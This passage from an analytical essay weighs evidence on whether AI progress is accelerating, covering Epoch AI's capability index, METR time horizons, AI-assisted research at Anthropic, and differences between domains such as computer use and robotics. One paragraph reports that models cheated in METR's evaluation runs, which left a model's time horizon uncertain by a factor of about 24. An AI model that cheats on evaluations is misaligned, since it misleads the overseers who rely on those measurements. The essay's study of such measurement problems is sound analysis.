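These calculations all assume that a unit stands for the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Lewis argued in *General capability* (August 2026) that nobody has good grounds for this assumption. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature whether water is cold or hot, so we can meaningfully say that a kettle heats up steadily. To say that AI is improving steadily, we would need a scale of capability with the same property.

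Lewis first argues that the distances between models depend on the curve Epoch AI chose. With a slope of 1, the logistic curve makes the gap between scores of 50% and 88% twice as large as the gap between 27% and 50%. A straight line would make it only about 1.7 times as large. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864, so the data don't show which distances are right.

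Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because any sensible curve would give much the same overall picture. He notes that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. But two scales can correlate this closely even when only one of them shows acceleration. The whole numbers from 1 to 10 also have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares, although the squares rise faster and faster.

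His second step is more serious. The method allows benchmarks to have different difficulties and slopes, but it assumes that their curves otherwise have the same shape. On every test, from common-sense reading to software repair, going from 27% to 50% has to represent as much progress as going from 73% to 88%. There is no obvious reason for this to be true. Without the assumption, the scores could be used to rank the models but not to determine the distances between them. Capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 would fit as well as 1, 2 and 10.

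The assumption matters most in comparisons between old and new tests. Suppose two models score 95% and 98% on an old test, and 30% and 60% on a new one. Their scores differ by 0.95 logits on the old test and 1.25 on the new one, so the new test seems about a third steeper. But if 1% of the old test's questions are faulty and its real ceiling is 99%, the difference on the old test becomes 1.42 logits, and the new test is now shallower. Ho and colleagues' fit gives little weight to differences of a few points, which limits the error. As a result, though, two models near the top of an old test provide little information about how its slope compares with a new test's.

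Lewis's third step concerns the people who make and choose the tests. They want benchmarks that separate the current models, so the tests change along with the models. If AI progress slowed while new tests became more sensitive to small differences, scores could keep rising at the usual pace. The equation can correct for this by giving the new tests steeper slopes, but only if the assumption about shape is right.

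Lewis found some evidence of such a change in Epoch AI's data. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values. If slopes became 1.5 times as steep and the rate of progress stayed the same, the lifetime formula implies that the time scores take to rise from 5% to 90% would fall from 2.3 years to about 1.6.

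Many of the newer tests cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where the new reasoning models were especially strong. Lewis suspects that this choice of tests, rather than faster progress, may explain an apparent speed-up in 2024. He admits his evidence is far from conclusive. Even if the slopes changed, the equation might have corrected for them properly. Older tests might also have shallow estimated slopes because most of the models in the data score close to the maximum on them.

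Lewis also uses an odd result from Ho and colleagues. With the earlier data included, GPT-4 is 0.6 units above GPT-3 and GPT-5 is 1.0 above GPT-4, though many people had felt that the first jump was bigger. Ho and colleagues suggest that either GPT-5 was less of a surprise because several good models came out between it and GPT-4, or the early data are too thin. Lewis thinks the distances are products of the method, so there is no reason to expect them to match people's impressions. The impressions are also poor evidence, because people compare a new model with whatever they used the month before.

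The last difficulty is that even a proper scale for answering benchmark questions wouldn't measure what people care about. Benchmarks would share such a scale if they all had the same shape and slope, because one unit of capability would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every test. Similarly, a student who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who gets 4.

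### What a defender of the scale can say

The scale predicts METR's time horizons, although it wasn't built to. METR measured these on its own set of tasks, using the time that skilled people needed to complete them. Ho and colleagues' capability scores matched the horizons well, even for models left out of the fit. The scores have a straight-line relationship with the logarithm of working time, which would be a strange coincidence if the distances between models were arbitrary.

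Lewis responds that the scale and METR's time horizons could share a distortion, because METR uses nearly the same logistic equation and its tasks also combine an easier, older set with a harder one. Two measures that both rise over time will also tend to correlate. The agreement is still some evidence for the scale, but less than an R² of 0.85 suggests.

The stability of the trend is only weak evidence that it is unbiased. It hardly changed when Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, so no single odd test can be responsible for it. But all the random selections came from the same collection, so a bias shared by most recent tests would affect every selection. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an earlier essay that Lewis cites, suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend may provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones.

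A better defence is that only a large distortion would overturn the main result. If real progress had halved while the index kept rising at the same rate, a gap between two models that should be 38% against 62% on the newer tests would have to appear as 27% against 73%. An error that big should show up in the scores of models that took both older and newer tests, at least where their scores on the older tests weren't too close to the maximum.

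Lewis accepts that capability is closer to a straight line in ECI than in an absurd alternative such as ECI raised to the power of 250, so the disagreement is partly about how much precision a claim needs. The scale is probably good enough to show that models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025 and didn't stop improving during that time. It is less reliable for showing that the speed of improvement changed by a factor of two, because failing to correct for slopes that had become 1.5 or 2 times steeper would produce an error of about that size.

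Epoch AI says in its FAQ that "absolute slope values are meaningless" but that a change in the index's slope indicates faster or slower progress. The second claim would be correct if the only uncertainty were where to put the zero and how large to make a unit, since neither affects whether one year's gain was twice another's. But if the scale may also be stretched in some places and squeezed in others, relative changes in slope are as uncertain as absolute slope values.

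Two checks would narrow the dispute. Epoch AI could estimate each model's capability using only benchmarks released before the model, which would remove any tests designed with that model's strengths in mind. It could also let the curve's shape vary between benchmarks and see how much the trend changes. In a related check, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculates each model's capability from the tests in one domain, such as mathematics. This shows how much a model's score depends on the choice of tests, but it uses the same curves as the general index.

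### If only the ranking is reliable

Even if Lewis is right about everything and the scores can only rank models from worst to best, much of the record would still hold, including every finish date. Finding a finish date only requires knowing when a system's score passed 90%, and the time since the test's release is measured in months, which are real units.

The delay between two models also stays the same however capability is measured. If one company's model reaches some level in March and a rival's model first matches it in September, the rival was six months behind. Researchers could check whether such delays have shortened over the years without measuring how large the improvements were.

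An order also shows which of two gaps is larger when one contains the other. GPT-4o is between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 must be larger than the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. An order doesn't show which is larger when the gaps are separate, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 and GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The number of places between two models in a ranking doesn't measure how much better one is than the other. A company could release one greatly improved model at the end of a year, or a hundred slightly better versions along the way. The final model would be the same, but it would rank one place above the previous best model in the first case and a hundred places above it in the second.

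Correcting for difficulty would also be impossible. The same models score lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on the first version, which would still show that it is harder, but not by how much. We therefore couldn't divide the difference in difficulty by the 11 months that systems took to pass ARC-AGI-2.

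## Testing whether the pace has increased

People who say that AI progress is accelerating may mean that it is fast, that it is faster than before, or that it keeps getting faster. If a capability index rises by 20 points in each of three years, progress may be fast, but it isn't accelerating. If the index rises by 10, 20 and then 20 points, progress sped up once, whereas rises of 10, 20 and then 40 mean that it kept speeding up. The last two cases look the same until the third year's result comes in.

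Showing that progress is fast requires one rate and something to compare it with, such as how long a new law takes to pass. Showing that progress is faster than before requires rates from two periods, measured on a scale whose units stay the same size. Lewis doubts that the ECI is such a scale. Showing that progress keeps getting faster requires rates from at least three periods, or a steadily steepening curve that predicts new results better than a single change in speed does.

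Exponential growth has sped up only if its doubling time has become shorter. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, it grows by more minutes each month than the month before. People often call this acceleration, even though the doubling time stays the same.

### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change in how fast ECI scores rose from December 2021 to December 2025. Out of 149 models, it used the 17 that set a new record. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a single date, tried 5,000 dates and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

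A broken line always fits at least as well as a single line, so Epoch AI also compared the two on standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, where lower scores are better. On the Akaike criterion, the broken line scored 43.6 and the single line 48.8. On the stricter Bayesian criterion, the broken line scored 47.0 and the single line 50.4. Epoch AI then resampled the data 2,000 times, and the broken line had the better Bayesian score in about 80% of the samples.

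A change of speed is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later speed to the earlier one runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Only six of the 17 records come from before the break, and Epoch AI advises caution with any score from before 2023. The intervals for those early scores extend further down than up. GPT-3.5, from March 2022, has an estimated score of 118.6 and an interval from 104 to 122, so it could have been much weaker than estimated but only slightly stronger. If the earliest models were weaker than estimated, early progress was faster and the speed-up in 2024 was smaller.

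The same data don't show that progress kept speeding up in 2025. The record rose from 132.3 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) in May 2024 to 142.3 (o1) that December, or about 18 points a year. It then rose to 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) by November 2025, or about 13 points a year. Single scores are uncertain by several points, so this doesn't prove a slowdown.

### Eight curves and four measures

That analysis compared the broken line only with a straight one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) covers eight curves and four measures of capability. The first two measures are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which rises in a straight line if the horizon doubles at a steady rate. The third is an index Epoch AI built from individual questions in several mathematics tests, including MATH and FrontierMath, using the same kind of equation as the ECI. The fourth is a similar index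 for WeirdML V2.

In the table, y is the score and t is the time in years. The curves are listed roughly from slowest to fastest growth.

| Curve | Formula | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | may jump, change or both |
| Broken line | one line, or two with a break between them | changes at most once |
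| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but less and less |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. A curve with many parameters can match old data by fitting the noise, but it will then predict new data badly. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later scores. It then added the next model and fitted the curves again, and so on to the end of the data. The main result was the average error over the next six months, a period chosen in advance.

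Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in scores, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted scores best.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs because developers haven't focused recent training on its conditions, which give a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its analysis might have missed a change in speed. The result is some evidence that the speed-up wasn't universal, but one index with a short history isn't enough to be sure.

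The test is also a little less strict than it sounds, because the people who chose the curves already knew about the later scores, even though the curves were fitted without them. By April 2026 reasoning models were widely known to have done well, but few people in 2023 would have thought to give them a separate line.

### Why several curves fit almost equally well

On each measure, other bending curves predicted nearly as well as the reasoning split, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. For example, three invented curves can all pass through 110 at the start, 126 after two years and about 155 after four. The first consists of two straight segments, rising 8 points a year and then 15.5.

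| Year | Broken line | Quadratic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 1 | 118 | 116 | 117 |
| 2 | 126 | 126 | 126 |
| 3 | 139 | 139 | 138 |
| 4 | 155 | 155 | 155 |
| 4.5 | 163 | 164 | 166 |
| 5 | 170 | 174 | 180 |
| 8 | 217 | 251 | 551 |

During the first four years the curves are less than two points apart, while the interval for a single good model, Gemini 3 Pro, is seven points wide. Six months later the curves differ by less than four points. After eight years the hyperbolic curve is more than 300 points above the broken line, and a year after that it goes to infinity.

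Four years of data can show that the pace changed, but not whether it will change again. If scores kept following the broken line, one more year of data would probably rule out the hyperbolic curve in this example. Distinguishing the broken line from the quadratic would take longer.

### METR's time horizon

Most benchmarks don't last long enough to show a change of pace. METR avoided this problem by measuring every task in the same unit, the time a skilled person needs to do it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks. The shortest tasks are single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the longest are research problems that experts work on for eight hours.

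METR has each model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, σ is again the logistic function, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the task length at which the success rate is σ(0), or 50%. Task length is measured by how long people take, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes or may run all night.

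The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that in late 2025 Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures imply a β of about 0.58, which means the model would complete about 72% of one-hour tasks and 40% of ten-hour tasks. The 50% horizon was very uncertain, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20, a range of three and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress.

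The doubling time depends heavily on the period measured. METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, gave a doubling time of 207 days. The other figures here come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), in which METR revised its tasks and results.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| 2019 onwards, revised | 196 days | 3.6 times |
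| 2023 onwards, revised | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards, revised | 89 days | 17 times |

The growth rate is modest in the first row and dramatic in the last, so people can quote whichever suits their argument. The last row covers only about two years, and people chose its starting point after seeing the results. The periods also overlap, so they don't cleanly compare before and after. Epoch AI fitted two lines to an earlier version of METR's data and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, much smaller than dividing 196 by 89 would suggest.

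In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%. The correction would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only three or four days, because a 20% cut is about a third of one doubling and there were about eight doublings between the start of 2024 and January 2026. Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a set of annotated charts, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, using data up to April 2026. This is almost the same as the January figure of 131 days.

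By then the best models had reached the limit of what these tasks could measure. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with them. Models that strong fail too rarely for the curve to show where their success rate is 50%.

Cheating by models has also made the pace harder to measure. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours), each based on a different way of scoring the runs in which the model cheated. The lowest must come from counting all of those runs as failures, and the highest from counting them all as successes. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or four and a half doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that is more than a year and a half of progress. METR didn't regard the figures as robust, and nobody can tell from them whether the doubling time changed in 2026.

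On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Continued exponential growth means progress is fast, but it isn't evidence that the doubling time has shortened.

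### What could have changed in 2024

Reasoning models seem to have arrived too late to explain the faster pace. OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview on 12 September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's estimated date for the increase and outside the 90% interval for that date.

The method can explain this, because Epoch AI's two lines have to meet and so can't show a sudden jump. Suppose the record was rising by 8 points a year, jumped by 3 points when o1-preview came out, and then rose by 15 a year. The later line, extended backwards, would cross the earlier one 3/7 of a year before the jump, in April 2024. The reasoning split in the second study allows for a jump, and it predicted better.

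OpenAI's models also fit this explanation. GPT-4o scored 128.3 on the ECI in May 2024, and GPT-4.1, which also answers without a long reasoning stage, scored 137.4 in April 2025. That is just under 10 points a year, close to the old pace. The reasoning model o3, released two days after GPT-4.1, scored 146.8. But Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct, another model without a long reasoning stage, had reached 145.3 by September 2025. The new training methods may have improved these models too, so the two groups aren't clearly separate.

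Reasoning models combined more reinforcement learning with more computation for each answer. Epoch AI points out that these changes came within the same few months, so trends over time can't separate their effects. Separating them requires running the same model with different amounts of computation. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, roughly 170 times as much computation raised o3's score by about 12 points. But o3 had far outscored earlier models even with the smaller amount, so extra computation for each answer probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

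Companies also released more models, which can make progress look faster. If 20 equally good models take a noisy test, the highest score will usually be higher than if five do. With errors of about 2 ECI points, the difference would be about 1.4 points. That would raise the record only once, whereas the observed change added about 7 points every year. Epoch AI also filled in scores between releases so that periods with many releases wouldn't count for more, and still found a speed-up on the same three measures.

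The remaining possibility is that the measures share a flaw. The three that showed faster progress all lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, and companies had made them a priority. The ECI and METR's horizon also use similar equations, and Lewis found that newer benchmarks have steeper slopes. The three results are therefore not three independent confirmations. They are good evidence that models improved faster at checkable technical tasks after 2024, but much weaker evidence about other abilities.

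### Did the pace rise again in 2026?

Up to September 2026, ECI scores showed no sign of a faster pace. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 thirteen months later, a gain of about 16 points a year, which is close to the rate since 2024.

The November figure is higher, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in Globaia's chart of Epoch AI's data. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year earlier, so the record rose by about 20 points in twelve months, compared with 15.5 under the old trend. This might be the start of a faster trend, but the extra 4 or 5 points come from one model. Epoch AI also recalculates every score when it adds new data, so scores from different editions may not match exactly. For example, GPT-4 was at 125.8 in one edition and is at 122 in Globaia's chart.

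Revenue also seems to have accelerated, but the combined revenue of several companies can grow faster each year even if none of them speeds up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Throughout, OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times. As Anthropic's share of the total grows, the combined growth rate rises. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5 times a year, and another starts with 10 and grows 10 times a year, their total grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third.

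The same thing can happen with the record for capability, which is set by whichever company is ahead. If a company that is improving faster overtakes the leader, the record will start to rise faster even though no company has changed its pace.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

One reason to expect the pace to keep rising is that AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. AI companies have reported a great deal of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, from March to October 2026, its agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

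In October 2026, OpenAI's agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could complete at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months, which is fast growth if researchers gave the agents similar work in both months. But the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, whereas Opus 4.5 had completed half of METR's nearly five-hour tasks in late 2025.

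Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures from OpenAI and Google prove that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Epoch AI has some evidence for the first point. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard it expects of employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores of any model. This is weak evidence about speed, however, because a model can fall well short of a good employee and still be improving faster than before.

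Researchers' estimates of their own speed are poor evidence. METR (2025) ran a randomised trial in which developers believed that AI tools made them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with the tools allowed. The trial covered early-2025 tools in one setting, so the 19% is out of date, but people may still misjudge the effect. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

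METR then published its own investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and took no payment. They saw the scores of unreleased models and figures on computing and headcount, and they held about 15 interviews. In return, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

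METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This claim covers only well-specified tasks. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion at length.

| Basis | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
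| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The measurements come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Globaia, the company's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. In *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne explains that Anthropic fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen earlier model, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic's index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores.

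The lower figure for all developers may mean that part of Anthropic's gain was catching up. The public index supports this, since Anthropic's newest model at the end of September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was three to four points behind GPT-5, and by November 2026 Anthropic was in the lead. METR also offers the opposite interpretation, that other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. In that case, those models' scores were too high and 1.4 is too low.

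The estimate also depends on a few models that the public can't use. Thezvi says the released models alone could instead fit one jump at Claude Mythos, with the rate otherwise unchanged. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. If released models are dated by release and unreleased ones by the end of training, the most recent progress will look faster than it was.

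Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more caveats from METR. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. This is the least certain part of the assessment. In informal polls, staff who used the newest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

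Individuals could become twelve times as fast at some of their work while their company moves only twice as fast. If AI makes 55% of the necessary work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half of what it was. The remaining work might include waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next.

Anthropic hasn't disputed the direction of the finding. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. He said Anthropic had removed the details because they were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR thought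 the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. Readers have to take much of this on trust, but METR had been willing to criticise the company in May.

Anthropic's models have likely improved faster since October 2025, but it is much less certain that they improved twice as fast. Even if both are true, progress will not necessarily keep speeding up. Globaia notes that METR's data fit a single jump in pace as well as they fit a feedback loop, in which each better model speeds up work on the next. If there was a single jump and the new pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If there is a feedback loop, 2027 will bring four to five years' worth, according to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

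### What a missed forecast shows

Three months before METR's report, even the most bullish of the same forecasters gave such a pace a less than 4% chance, according to Globaia. Their error shows that progress was faster than they expected. Showing that it accelerated requires a comparison with earlier progress, although people often treat surprises like this as proof.

The language model Gopher beat a forecast for MMLU in 2021, but that doesn't show that progress was accelerating. The forecast was for scores to rise from the first record of 48.9%, in September 2020, to 57.1% by June 2022, a gain of under 5 points a year. Gopher scored 60% in December 2021, a gain of about 9 points a year. Progress was nearly twice as fast as forecast, but these results give only one measured rate, which is consistent with a steady gain of 9 points a year.

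GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, a gain of 26 points in 15 months, compared with 11 points in the previous 15 months. Measured in logits, which allow for the shape of the scale, the second gain was about three times as large as the first. This is evidence that progress on MMLU accelerated, and it does not depend on anyone having made a forecast.

Results that fall short of a forecast don't prove a slowdown. Naam notes that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than *AI 2027* had predicted, but that scenario assumed very rapid growth, so the horizon could have fallen short while growing at a constant rate or even speeding up.

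## Why some domains are mastered faster than others

Rates of AI progress differ widely between domains. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine benchmarks. In science questions, mathematics and software, the length of task that models could complete was doubling every two to six months (a 4- to 64-fold increase per year). For Tesla's self-driving software, it was doubling about every 20 months (a 1.5-fold increase per year).

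### How METR compared domains

METR ran almost no new tests for this study. It took scores that others had published and worked backwards to the time horizon that would produce them, using the formula

chance of success = c + (1 − c) × σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

As before, h is the model's horizon and t is the time a person needs. The new term c is the chance of guessing the answer, such as 1/4 for a question with four options. With METR's usual β of about 0.6, each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

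Where METR had results for individual tasks, or separate results for easy and hard tasks, it estimated h and β together. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed that β was 0.6 and looked for the h that fitted the score. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 4 minutes, the other half take 16, and nobody can guess the answers. A model with a horizon of 4 minutes would complete 50% of the short tasks and 23% of the long ones, so a score of about 37% implies a horizon of 4 minutes.

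The method is much less reliable for high scores. In the same example, a score of 90% implies a horizon of about two hours, although no task takes longer than 16 minutes. If β were really 1.2, the same score would imply under 40 minutes. When METR tried the shortcut on its own tasks, the results were usually within 25% of the original horizons and never off by a factor of two. But many of the human completion times are rough. For the MATH benchmark, they come from one METR researcher, Thomas Kwa, who timed himself on 28 questions.

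### Low levels and slow rates

A domain can lag because AI systems started far behind in it or because they are improving slowly. In March 2025, time horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but growing at a similar rate. A 50-fold increase takes between five and six doublings, or about two years at four months each, so computer use was about two years behind.

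Driving had the slow rate. At 20 months per doubling, making up a factor of 50 would take over nine years.

METR had to estimate the driving figure differently. It used a website that collects Tesla owners' reports of how far their cars drive between disengagements, the moments when a person has to take over. METR converted miles into minutes using assumed speeds for cities and highways. A car that fails at a constant rate, once every 100 minutes on average, has a 50% chance of lasting 69 minutes, so METR would put its horizon at 69 minutes.

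Owners may use the system only where they expect it to work, which would make the measured horizon too long. If they try harder roads as the software gets better, the measured growth will also be too slow. METR thinks Waymo, Google's sister company, is far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed for a comparison. The 20-month figure therefore applies to one company's product up to 2025, and the rate for the best self-driving cars could be quite different.

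A time horizon makes little sense for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR ran a small OpenAI model on a test that marks which parts of each video contain the answer, and found no clear link between the length of those parts and the model's success. A question about an hour-long film may depend on only a few scenes, so a longer film doesn't necessarily make it harder.

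### Computer use since 2025

The main test of computer use, *OSWorld*, came out in April 2024. People completed about 72% of its tasks, and the best model completed 12%. By August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on a corrected version, and the best specialised agent had reached 90.2%. The rise from 12% to 86% is about 1.6 logits a year, almost the same rate as on SWE-bench Verified.

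These tasks take a person about two minutes. In June 2026 the same research group released *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), whose 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One task is to submit an expenses claim using a guide to the rules, emailed receipts, bank records and an earlier claim, while new emails change what the claim should contain. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on the corrected first version of OSWorld but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

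Scores on the new test have since risen, though it is hard to tell how fast. In November 2026, *Computer Use*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the test, listed Claude Opus 5 twice with the same settings, at 44.33% and 31.43%, without explaining the difference. According to Steel.dev, a website that tracks such results, a second release in August changed the tasks and the grading, OpenAI and Google report results on only part of the test, and Anthropic modified tasks for one of its runs.

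AI systems still seem less capable at computer use than at software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take over 163 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, had a time horizon of nearly five hours on METR's software tasks. But a task's length explains less of its difficulty in computer use than in software. The models found 44% of the tasks that a skilled person finishes within half an hour hard. One obstacle is a pop-up window that keeps moving. A person can close it, but a model that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the button used to be.

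### Robot arms

In robotics, the newest results come from general models that were not built to control robots. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026) describes a harness from Apple that gives a language model camera images and lets it write code and move a robot arm directly. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 35.2% of attempts with this harness, and Claude Opus 5.5, released ten months later, succeeded in 82.8%. That is a rise of about 2.6 logits a year, faster than on *OSWorld* or SWE-bench Verified. Some of the rise may be because the harness suits newer models, since it leaves out ready-made routines for grasping and placing that helped weaker ones.

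Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored slightly higher, at 85.6%. Bagherieh and colleagues traced 121 of the model's 173 failures to faults in the benchmark, such as objects too heavy or awkwardly shaped for the gripper, so the highest score achievable in practice may be around 90%.

The harness also worked on real robots. With Opus 5.5, it succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on 12 tasks, such as nesting cups or putting every tool except the hammer into a bin. The two leading specialised robot models succeeded in 49 and 30. The comparison slightly favoured Opus 5.5, because it could recover after a collision stopped the arm, while such a collision ended the trial for the specialised models. Opus 5.5 also took longer, averaging 280 seconds per successful trial, including 211 seconds of reasoning, compared with 44 and 62 seconds for the specialised models.

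Robot arms are no longer an example of slow progress. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November 2026, while Fable 5.1, released about ten weeks earlier, scored 27.6%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports these figures from Anthropic. Tabletop tasks like these are much easier than housework, where Margondai and colleagues put robots' success rate at 12%.

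### Answers a computer can check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. In competition mathematics, a program can compare a model's answer with the correct one almost instantly, so a developer can have the model try millions of problems and reinforce the reasoning that worked. This is not possible for business plans, which people would have to grade themselves. Automatic checking also makes performance easier to measure, which helps developers notice what works.

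The fastest growth METR found fits this explanation. The horizon doubled about every three months on practice versions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

An automatic check is evidently not enough for fast progress. Scripts check *OSWorld*'s tasks, yet models were about two years behind in computer use. Progress on WeirdML, whose tasks are checked by running code, did not speed up when reasoning models arrived.

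The checks can also be wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts mistaken. In 10.7% of the runs the model had done the task, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. One agent correctly listed five book recommendations and was still marked as failing. A developer who trained a model against such a checker would sometimes penalize it for correct work. This may partly explain why checkable computer tasks have been less useful for training than mathematics problems, though nobody has measured the effect.

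### Cheap practice

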